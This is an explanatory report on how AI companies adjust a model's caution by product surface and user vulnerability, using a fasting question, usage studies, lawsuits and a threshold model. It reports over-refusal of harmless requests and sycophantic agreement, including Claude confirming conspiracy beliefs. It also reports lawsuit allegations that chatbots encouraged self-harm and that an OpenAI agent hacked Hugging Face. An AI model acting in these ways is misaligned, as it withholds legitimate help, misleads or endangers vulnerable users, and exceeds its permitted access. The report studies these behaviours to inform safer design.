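# Adjusting AI caution to the deployment surface and the likely vulnerability of users

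## What is being adjusted, and for whom

AI companies offer the same language model through several products and sometimes want it to behave differently in each. A company may set the model to add warnings, leave out details or refuse more readily in a public chat app than in software that a hospital gives its doctors. It may also want a 14-year-old to get a different reply from a 40-year-old. A deployment surface is the product or channel through which people reach a model. A vulnerable user is someone more likely than most people to be harmed by a given answer because of age, illness, crisis, isolation or circumstances. Companies, and lately lawmakers, have tied rules on caution to both the deployment surface and the user's vulnerability.

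Take one question: "How long can I go without eating to lose weight quickly?" Suppose four people send it, word for word.

A fifteen-year-old asks a chat app on her phone how long she can go without food. She is still growing, and she may take a figure in hours or days as permission or as a goal. A good reply explains why going without food is a poor way to lose weight at her age, perhaps asks what prompted the question, and suggests talking to a parent, a school nurse or a doctor.

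An adult with an eating disorder sends the same message from the same app. He is free to eat what he likes, and he probably knows more about calories than most people, so a lecture on nutrition would be useless. A calorie figure would harm him if he took it as a target. A good reply leaves it out and focuses on how he is doing and where he can get specialist help.

A programmer sends a question about short fasts through the model's programming interface (API) to see how the model handles health questions. She has bare API access, meaning she has not added a system message, the text that describes where the model is deployed and sets out how it should behave. Nobody will skip a meal because of the reply. The model can help her by giving the plain answer it would give a capable adult at no special risk, covering what short fasts do, when they become dangerous and who should not try them.

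A dietitian pastes a patient's question about fasting into her clinic's software, word for word. She wants to know what to screen for, which medicines make fasting dangerous, and how to restart feeding safely after a long fast, so a helpline number would waste her time.

The model receives the same eleven words from all four people, but only the first two need a careful answer, meaning one changed to protect a vulnerable user. Being too cautious and not being cautious enough also do different amounts of harm, so a company has to weigh both mistakes against the likely mix of people on each surface.

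Sometimes a user's wording reveals that they are vulnerable. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who hates being fat and asks how to starve without others noticing. The approved reply sympathises, advises against starvation and offers to suggest alternatives. Few people would object to that reply. The fasting question is harder because a healthy adult could easily have written it.

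### Who stands between the model and the user

On a consumer surface, such as the ChatGPT app, the AI company serves users directly, and almost anyone can sign up. The company writes the system message, manages their accounts and decides what the app remembers.

A developer surface involves a second party, the developer, which is a person or company that builds on a model through its API. The developer writes its own instructions and decides what its users see, and the AI company has no direct relationship with those users. OpenAI concedes that a model reached this way cannot tell whether there is any end user apart from the developer.

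An enterprise surface adds a business customer that gives the model to its own staff, clients, patients or pupils, often through software bought from someone else. This organisation knows its users by name, and it can choose who gets access, train them and take responsibility for what they do. Where the users are professionals, like the dietitian, a trained person also reads the model's answer before it reaches anyone at risk.

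OpenAI's chain of command, which ranks instructions by priority, allows for these differences. Root rules hold everywhere. Below them are system-level rules, which only OpenAI can set. OpenAI says it has this level because it may want to vary rules by surface and by user characteristics such as age. Then come developer-level rules, user-level rules and guidelines, which context alone can override. The default that medical answers should carry a short disclaimer is a developer-level rule, so the developer of a clinic's software can switch it off, but a member of the public using the chat app cannot.

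OpenAI has since replaced that version. Its October 2026 notice, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, presents a document reorganised around five values, including harm minimization and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the ranking, the chain of command, fundamentally unchanged.

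Many products fit more than one of these categories. A school account comes with an organisation's contract, like the clinic's software, but its users are as young as anyone on the consumer app. OpenAI gives the example of an algebra tutor whose developer has told the model that the user is in ninth grade, so about 14 or 15. The developer included the grade to stop the tutor giving away solutions, but if the pupil asked about fasting, the pupil's age would be the most useful fact the model had.

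Third-party apps are harder to classify. When a small firm builds a companion chatbot (one that offers continuing, personal or emotional conversation), its users see a consumer app, but the AI company receives their messages through the API, as it does programmers' tests. A company that assumed its API users were programmers would badly misjudge a lonely person using the chatbot. Consumer products can also include the work of outside developers, who can write instructions for custom versions of ChatGPT. A company can also divide one surface by age, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT for Teens, though testers quoted in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) found that its guardrails did not work as promised.

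### Vulnerability as a label and as layers

The quickest way to write a rule about vulnerable people is to name groups, such as children or patients. Research ethics committees, which decide whether medical studies may go ahead, have tended to do this. According to *Ethical challenges in global health-related stigma research*, once a committee classes a population as vulnerable, protecting its members often means excluding them from research, and the label is hard to remove and can deepen the stigma they already face.

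The bioethicist Florencia Luna instead describes people as having layers of vulnerability, which "may be acquired, as well as removed, one by one" (quoted in *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*). One of her examples, retold in *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration*, is a woman in a country that restricts reproductive rights. She is vulnerable because she lives under those laws, not because she is a woman. If she is also poor and cannot read, she has more layers than a rich, educated woman in the same city. She would lose one layer if she lived in a country without those restrictions.

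*Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* later made the idea more exact by defining a layer as a disposition that raises the risk of harm in a specific context. Its source may be internal, like age or a medical condition, or external, like a policy or a social setting. A trigger is whatever turns the disposition into harm.

This fits the four people rather well. The fifteen-year-old has a layer from her age and may gain another if her friends are all dieting. The man with the eating disorder may have been well for two years and relapsed last month, and the number of hours in a chatbot's reply could be his trigger. The dietitian may also be vulnerable despite her job, since she may have had an eating disorder herself and may sometimes be asking for herself rather than for a patient.

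A rule based on a label such as "under 18" is easy to administer because the label has a definite meaning, users can predict what will follow from it, and a regulator can check whether a company applied it. But the rule treats a 17-year-old writing a biology essay like a 13-year-old who has stopped eating lunch, and it does nothing for the man with the eating disorder. A rule based on layers could tell these people apart, but it needs evidence about someone's present state, which the model has only if the person supplies it or the system infers it. It also needs a way to stop applying once the layer has gone, which a label such as "patient" does not provide.

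OpenAI uses both labels and context. The label it uses most clearly is age. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that the company would apply different rules to teenagers while following the internal motto "Treat our adult users like adults". OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists topics that call for extra care with users under 18, including body image and disordered eating. For adults, the company relies more on context. When someone writes that they have lost their job, cannot pay the rent and want to know where to buy a rope, OpenAI wants the model to respond to the risk of suicide and not answer the shopping question. The company mostly rules out other labels. Under its fairness rule, models should not discriminate on demographic details or protected traits when helping people decide things, unless law or context requires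 it, and age limits are the exception it names. Giving every young woman a careful answer about food because eating disorders are more common among young women would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

There is some evidence that vulnerability comes in degrees and changes how safe a given text is. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to health and money questions modelled on Reddit posts. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a particular person. Health care and financial advice professionals had written the personal profiles, and the most vulnerable people had several problems at once, such as heavy debt, isolation and chronic illness. The answers scored about 5, or "safe", for the generic user and 5 to 6 for people of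 low vulnerability. At medium vulnerability, the health answers scored about a point lower and the financial answers hardly changed. For the most vulnerable people, the score was 3, or "somewhat unsafe".

The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. The researchers did not validate the judge at scale against human experts, and a judge that has just received a page about a user's misfortunes may give almost any answer a lower score. Still, the text of the answers had not changed. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added personal facts to the questions, choosing either what users said they would disclose or what professionals thought relevant to safety. Neither set of facts closed the gap completely, so a company cannot rely on users alone to mention what puts them at risk.

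### The forms that caution takes

Applied to the fasting question, caution can be light or heavy:

- The model can answer in full and add a sentence, for instance that people with diabetes should see a doctor before fasting.
- It can keep the facts and change the manner, acknowledging the person's worry about their weight before getting to them.
- It can ask something first, such as what the person hopes to achieve. OpenAI limits this for possibly illicit requests, where its models should never ask about intent just to decide whether to refuse.
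- It can explain the dangers of fasting in general terms and omit the hours and days.
- It can refer the person to a doctor, a helpline or someone they trust, alongside an answer or in place of one.
- It can refuse, with or without offering something else.

These forms can be combined, and the heavier ones do not always protect the user more. In one OpenAI example, a user on a video call asks whether they are chopping vegetables correctly, and their grip is loose enough for the knife to slip. OpenAI marks a bare recommendation to seek professional guidance as a failure, because it leaves the grip uncorrected. With omission, users cannot see what the model left out, so they do not know to look elsewhere, as they could after a warning or a refusal. OpenAI's honesty default treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding as a lie of omission,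 so a model that leaves out the figure should normally say so.

Too much caution is called over-refusal, and researchers usually study it with harmless questions that look dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program, and *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) includes a model that declined a harmless translation. Stronger safety training tends to make over-refusal worse, which is why *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures it together with compliance with harmful requests.

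Those test questions are harmless whoever asks them, but the risk of answering the fasting question depends on who is asking. Withholding the details is over-refusal when the dietitian asks, but good care when the man with the eating disorder does. For adjusted caution, then, over-refusal has to mean refusing or watering down an answer that would have been harmless and useful to the person asking, so it cannot be measured with a list of prompts that doesn't say who is asking.

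### Harm to the user and harm to others

These adjustments concern harm to the person who asks. Kempermann and colleagues call protection against such harm "user welfare safety" and contrast it with protection against threats to society at large, such as cyberattacks. Instructions for making a nerve agent are just as dangerous to other people whether the person asking is fifteen, depressed or testing an API, because one malicious person on any surface is enough to cause the harm and a recipe is easy to pass on.

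This kind of caution therefore varies little between products. OpenAI bans detailed instructions for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons at root level, where no developer or system message can lift the ban. It also bars a precise methamphetamine recipe regardless of context. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the general design as a small set of rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults that people can change.

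A user's stated intent can change the answer in such cases. In a pair of examples from OpenAI, the model calculates the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who just asks, but refuses someone who says they are building one. A laboratory might also vouch for its staff, but that would be evidence of whether they can be trusted, not of how easily an answer could hurt them.

OpenAI also puts its rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm at root level, so some protection of the user is as fixed as the ban on weapons help. The model can still adjust to the user within that rule. Altman, for example, would have it help an adult, but not a teenager, write a story that depicts a suicide. The person asking is also not always the person at risk. A wrestling coach who asks the fasting question on behalf of his team is a capable adult in no danger himself, but he will pass the plain answer on to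 a group of fifteen-year-olds.

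## Evidence of harm on consumer, developer and business products

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have measured how often people in distress use their chat apps. Families and state governments have also sued over ChatGPT and Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. The companies' figures mostly show how often something occurs among a known number of users or conversations. Some are associations, such as one between heavy use and loneliness, that don't establish what causes what. The lawsuits contain allegations that give one side's account, often about a single person.

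### Signs of distress in chat apps

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week and the share of messages that contain such signs. The last column below multiplies the user shares by 800 million, the approximate number of weekly ChatGPT users that *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites.

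| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several of these signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes hints and suicidal thoughts.

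To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, asked outside mental health experts to review them, and used a detection system to flag conversations. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change the results a lot when measuring something so rare. Suppose 7 in every 10,000 users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system flags all 7 and another 7 by mistake. It would classify more than 99.9% of the other users correctly, but the published rate would still be twice the true one. A real system also misses people, which lowers the estimate. The figures are good enough to show that the absolute numbers are large, but I would not rely on the difference between 0.07% and 0.15%.

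Signs of distress in a conversation also do not show that the chatbot caused harm. Some of those 1.2 million people may have got help from the conversation, and many would have been in the same state if they had never opened the app. To estimate harm, one would at least need to know how often ChatGPT answered them badly. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of replies falling short of its standards in mental health conversations by 65%, but it does not give the original rate. It gives absolute scores only for test conversations, which it chose for their difficulty, and says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

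Sharma and colleagues, two of them at Anthropic, counted conversations instead of people. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat app, over a week in December 2025. About one in 300 (0.33%) contained signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an imminent threat to the user's safety. This rate is well above any of OpenAI's figures, but it doesn't show that Claude attracts more troubled people, because a conversation contains many messages, a user may have many conversations in a week, and the two companies used different thresholds.

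### What people bring to a chatbot

According to Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), only 2.9% of Claude.ai conversations were personal exchanges motivated by emotional or psychological needs. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. Requests for dangerous weight-loss advice, which are similar to the fasting question, did appear in coaching conversations, and Claude often pushed back on them.

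A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of people sought personal guidance. This doesn't show that emotional use doubled, because the later study counted anyone who asked what they should do in their own life, including whether to take a job or how to handle a debt. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these conversations, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%.

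Some of these users told Claude that they were asking an AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. They asked about topics such as medication doses and infant care. A bad answer is more dangerous to someone with nobody to correct it, and referring that person to a professional does little to help. Anthropic did not publish a count of these users, so the study does not show how common their situation is.

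Both studies describe language in transcripts. In 2025, Anthropic found that people tended to express themselves slightly more positively at the end of a supportive conversation than at the start. It cautioned that this does not show a lasting benefit, and noted that people often state a problem first and then discuss it in more neutral terms, which would produce the same pattern.

### Conversations that may distort a user's judgement

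Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, with moral judgements that were not really their own, or with decisions they had handed over to the model. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what happened to the person afterwards.

In one pattern, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them. In another, users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, appeared to send them with few changes, and came back for more. Some later regretted it and said the messages were not really them.

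Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Transcripts contained evidence that the harm had happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief, in 0.048% of conversations for distorted beliefs and 0.018% for distorted actions. These two rates are probably underestimates, since a person who acts on bad advice and regrets it has no particular reason to return to the chat and mention it.

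One language model screened out conversations with little relevance, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model could rate every moderate case as severe and still pass. The rates for severe cases are therefore more doubtful than the agreement figure suggests.

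The association with vulnerability matters most for adjusted caution. When users were rated as more vulnerable, a larger share of conversations had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and harm seemed to have occurred in a larger share of those conversations. This could be because vulnerable people are easier to mislead. But the same model rated the user's vulnerability and the reply's faults from the same transcript, and signs of distress throughout a conversation may have led it to rate both higher. Kempermann and colleagues' study of invented users has a similar weakness.

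Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favorably than average. A company that waited for complaints would therefore miss much of the problem, at least in the short run. The share of such conversations in the same feedback data also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. The users who send feedback may have changed, or people may have come to trust AI with more personal matters.

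A chatbot can do this kind of damage by agreeing too readily with the user, which is called sycophancy. In its 2026 study, Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where users sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was also higher when users argued back (18%) than when they did not (9%). Someone who is sure that their partner is plotting against them will probably argue back more than most, so the model may agree most often with the people it would harm most by agreeing. Anthropic did not test that or follow up on what people did with the advice.

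### Loneliness and heavy use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They tested whether chatbots make people lonelier, which transcripts cannot show. The 981 participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. At the start and end they measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

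People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. The trial randomly assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, so the link between heavy use and loneliness is only an association. Someone whose month was going badly may have talked to ChatGPT more because of it.

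On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also socialised less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The randomised comparisons gave mixed results. At equal daily use, people given a voice chatbot were less lonely and less dependent than people given a text one, but the advantage faded among heavy users. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could choose any topic. People given a voice chatbot also talked for longer, so comparing them with text users who talked for the same time partly undoes the randomisation.

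The participants were also unlike the people at the centre of the lawsuits. Their average age was about 40, and nearly three-quarters had never used a companion chatbot. They averaged a little over five minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. The trial gives some reason to treat long daily use as a warning sign in adults, but very little information about a lonely 15-year-old who talks to a companion for hours.

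### Teenagers

A July 2025 survey by the US nonprofit Common Sense Media found that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and that over half used them regularly, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. These figures measure use, not harm. The 72% includes teenagers who chatted once with a cartoon character for fun as well as those who confide in a chatbot every night.

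OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT are more reassuring. The company says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI released these figures in reply to a lawsuit, and neither rules out a serious problem in a minority. A girl who uses ChatGPT for chemistry homework can also ask it how long she can go without food. And if 95% of teenagers spent five minutes a day on the app while the other 5% spent three hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

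The companion app Character.AI has more than 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million, or about one in ten, are registered to minors, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The real share of minors could be quite different, because a child who registered as an adult would not be counted as a minor and some people have more than one account.

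### The cases against Character.AI

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had been having sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*. Other families also sued, and in one case a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The families' claims included negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices. Their lawyers also argued that Google was responsible, because Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology while working there.

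Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle the cases in principle but did not disclose the terms, and Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The dismissal left undecided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death, so that claim remains an allegation. It was still serious enough to change the product. In October 2025, while the suits were pending, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. The families' lawyers worried about how suddenly losing these chats would affect young people who had come to depend on the characters.

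The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that several states opened investigations after the 2024 suit and identified potential breaches of consumer protection and privacy law. Some Character.AI characters presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. The states' findings are firmer evidence than a private complaint because investigators examined the company, but no court has found a breach.

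In the bankruptcy, Character.AI planned to auction the platform on 1 December 2026 along with its users' private chats. According to the Oregon Department of Justice, these include children's conversations about self-harm and suicide. Oregon objected that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete chats. Confiding in a chatbot can therefore harm a vulnerable person even if every reply was good.

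### General chatbots in court

Families have made similar allegations about ChatGPT, which was not built as a companion. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, claim that it acted as a "suicide coach" before he died. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for his death.

A coordinated proceeding in California now covers many such cases. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that it included 33 at the start of December. In the Lebanese family's case, the father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led to his 15-year-old son's death.

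Some of the lawsuits involve adults, and some are not about companionship. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off the medicine that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened delusions he had shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. If the allegations are true, an age check would not have protected either of them.

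Thirty-three cases among hundreds of millions of users cannot establish a rate of harm, because most people who are harmed never sue, and some who do sue may be wrong about the cause. If the cases reach trial, they can provide detail that the usage studies lack, because a person's whole history of conversations can be examined alongside what is known about their life at the time.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews the eight new complaints, in which the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. They allege that it called ChatGPT safe when it was harmful, and that parents relied on that claim. The states cite cases in which ChatGPT allegedly assisted with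 suicide or violence, gave dangerous medical advice or encouraged paranoia. They also argue that OpenAI made its models agreeable and emotionally expressive to keep people using them, and that it collected children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks.

Arizona also says that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. The states want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*).

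OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It says that the app is for people aged 13 and over, that users under 18 need a parent's permission, and that the teenage version reduces exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content. It also wants industry-wide rules.

The eight states that sued OpenAI on the same day share lawyers, and their suits contain long identical passages, so it would be more accurate to treat the suits as one set of allegations than as eight separate judgements that ChatGPT is dangerous. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, so the allegations may also be out of date. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous, and the test results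 in which its guardrails failed give them some support. Even a complete victory for the states would mainly establish that OpenAI misled people about safety, and would not show how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

### Developer and business products

The usage studies don't show that developer and enterprise surfaces are safer, because they barely covered those surfaces. Anthropic drew its 2025 sample of 4,459,238 conversations from Free and Pro accounts, which leaves out business accounts and the API. Sharma and colleagues also used only consumer accounts. OpenAI's estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, with no separate figure for people whose employer or school supplies it.

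Developer products may be more harmful in some cases. Anthropic warned in its 2025 study that platforms built for roleplay, companionship, medical advice or therapy "may see very different patterns" from Claude.ai. Small firms build such products through the API, so a low rate of distress on Claude.ai does not show that the rate is low among their users.

Reported harm may be scarce on these surfaces because they have fewer vulnerable users, the AI companies monitor them less, or people report less of what goes wrong.

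The best evidence that developer and business products have fewer vulnerable users comes from differences in risk between tasks. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations. If API and business customers mostly use models for technical work, their average conversation is probably safer than the average conversation on consumer products.

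An average can hide a much higher rate on some topics, though. If nine in ten conversations with a company chatbot were about software and one in ten was about relationships, the overall rate would be at most about 1.7%, far below the 8% for relationships. But an employee who asked it about a failing marriage would be no safer than someone who asked the same thing on a consumer app, and might be less safe if the company had relaxed the model's caution because it assumed everyone was writing code.

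Some organisations also specifically serve vulnerable people. A hospital that offers a chatbot to psychiatric patients is a business customer, but its chatbot has a far higher proportion of at-risk users than ChatGPT does. A dietitian at a clinic and a patient using the clinic's app at home may both reach the model through the same customer's account, so the type of contract doesn't distinguish them. Conversely, Anthropic found mental health professionals drafting clinical documents on its consumer app.

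The direct evidence is weakest for ordinary workplaces. None of these studies gives a rate of harm among employees using a chatbot supplied by their employer. But employees can be vulnerable too. If OpenAI's figure of 0.15% a week held for a firm where 10,000 employees use its chatbot, about 15 of them would show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. People in work are on average healthier than the general population and use an employer's tool mainly for work, so the true number is probably lower, but it is unlikely to be zero.

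Those 15 people might also be harder to recognise. An employee who suspects that a manager can read the logs has good reason to leave out anything personal. A man with an eating disorder might ask his employer's chatbot only how long he can go without eating, though he would have mentioned his relapse on his own phone. Even if the same people were asking, the model would have fewer signs of vulnerability at work on which to base the decision to give the careful answer.

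The complaints do describe one serious harm outside the chat app, but it had nothing to do with a user's vulnerability. The states cite an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, which hacked the AI company Hugging Face in an incident discovered in July 2026. Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of such agents. The incident shows that a surface with few vulnerable users can be dangerous in other ways.

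Monitoring and reporting are harder to assess because the question is why evidence from developer and business products is missing. OpenAI and Anthropic produced the rates above from conversations on their own apps. When a developer or business customer runs the product, it may be the only party able to connect a bad answer with what happened to the person afterwards, and it has little commercial reason to publish what it finds. A patient harmed by a reply from a clinic's AI product would probably complain to the clinic and might never learn which company's model wrote it. The lawsuits may also be skewed towards consumer products, because grieving families already know the names ChatGPT and Character.AI.

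These explanations lead to different predictions, so researchers could test them. If business surfaces have fewer vulnerable users, the method that Sharma and colleagues used on Claude.ai should find lower rates of severe vulnerability in a sample of business conversations, including those about health and relationships. If the difference disappears when researchers compare conversations on the same topics, the protection comes from the kind of work people do there, not from the surface. If the rates are similar but complaints are rarer on business surfaces, the main difference is in how often people report harm. Until someone runs these tests, the evidence supports greater confidence about a coding tool than about a relationship chatbot, but not about API or business products in general.

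## Turning the likely mix of users into a level of caution

A company has to choose a default reply to the fasting question for each surface before it knows which of the four people is asking. It can use three quantities to work out which reply does more good.

Let p be the chance that the person asking is vulnerable to this answer. Let H be the harm avoided when a vulnerable user gets the careful answer instead of the plain one, and let C be the value lost when anyone else gets it. If everyone gets the careful answer, each question avoids pH of harm on average and loses (1 − p)C of value. The careful answer is therefore better when

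pH > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + H) > C, and dividing by C + H gives

p > C/(C + H).

The right-hand side is the threshold. Doctors use a formula of the same form when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease. They divide the harm of treating a healthy person by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating a sick one, and treat if the chance of disease is higher than the result.

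The chance p describes the people who ask this question, who may differ a lot from the surface's users as a whole. If 0.5% of an app's users had an eating disorder, and those users were four times as likely as everyone else to ask about fasting, about 2% of the people asking would have one. So a company cannot simply use OpenAI's weekly shares of users in distress as p. H counts only the harm that the careful answer prevents. If the man with the eating disorder would find the figure on a website a minute later, H is small, even if the figure is very dangerous to him.

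### The fasting question in numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Let C, the loss to a healthy adult who wanted a figure in hours and did not get it, be 1, and let H be 200. The threshold is then 1/201, or about 0.5%. Suppose p is 2% on a consumer app and 0.1% for bare API access. The table shows what happens if 10,000 people on each surface get the careful answer, first with C at 1 and then with C at 0.1.

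| Surface | C | Harm avoided | Value lost | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app (p = 2%) | 1 | 40,000 | 9,800 | Careful |
| Bare API access (p = 0.1%) | 1 | 2,000 | 9,990 | Plain |
| Consumer app (p = 2%) | 0.1 | 40,000 | 980 | Careful |
| Bare API access (p = 0.1%) | 0.1 | 2,000 | 999 | Careful |

In the lower two rows, the company has written a better careful answer. It explains what a short fast does to the body, who should not try one and when to stop. It leaves out only the figure that someone could take as a target, and it states that the figure has been left out. A healthy adult loses a tenth as much as before, so the threshold drops to about 0.05% and the careful answer is the better choice on both surfaces.

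With H at 200, the two surfaces therefore need different replies only if C is between about 0.2 and 4. Both should give the careful answer if C is lower, and even the consumer app should give the plain one if C is higher. So a company that lowers C by making its careful answers less burdensome also has less need to know who its users are.

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003) made a similar case in *Regulation for Conservatives* for "asymmetric paternalism", rules that greatly help people who would otherwise make a mistake and do little or no harm to everyone else.

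### Asking before answering

The model can also ask the user a question before deciding how cautious to be. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's value as how much the reply is expected to improve the result of the model's best decision. The model should ask only if that value outweighs the user's time and effort. The paper's method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 test conditions, on tasks ranging from guessing an animal to diagnosing a disease.

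With C back at 1, the consumer app gives everyone the careful answer, for an average loss of 0.98 per user question. Asking users a question that identified everyone vulnerable would remove that loss, so it would be worth 0.98. With bare API access, where everyone gets the plain answer, asking it would be worth only 0.2, the average harm from the plain answer there.

But people hide problems, especially eating disorders. Suppose half of the vulnerable users on the consumer app say nothing is wrong. Among everyone who says so, about 1% are still vulnerable, which is above the 0.5% threshold. The app should then give the careful answer whatever people say, so asking wastes their time. Asking is useful only if more than about three-quarters of vulnerable users answer truthfully.

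Suppose that nine in ten vulnerable users say so when asked, that nobody else claims to be vulnerable, and that being asked makes the outcome 0.1 worse for each user. Asking is then the best choice when p is between about 0.06% and 4.3%. Below that range the model should give the plain answer without asking, and above it the careful one. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived a similar pair of thresholds for medical tests, which are worth doing only when the chance of disease lies between the two.

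*CAPTURE* (2026), a study of AI agents that remember their users' preferences, offers a simpler rule for unreliable replies. The agent should ask if its chance of being wrong without asking exceeds the burden of the question plus the error rate of the reply. The proof assumes that all mistakes are equally bad and that replies are wrong equally often in both directions. The fasting question meets neither condition, since one mistake is 200 times worse than the other and far more people would hide an eating disorder than invent one.

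The model's choice of questions also matters. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a benchmark that computes how much each missing fact could change the best decision and gives high scores to agents that find the few that matter. For the fasting question, the person's age and any history of eating disorders could change the reply.

*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues) tested how much facts about the user help, using 14,000 scenarios on subjects such as health, money and relationships. When six models received a profile of the user, the average safety score of their answers rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. An agent that chose which facts to ask for needed 2.7 questions on average and improved scores by up to 31.6%. These scores rate the text of the answers, so they don't show how much harm the questions would prevent.

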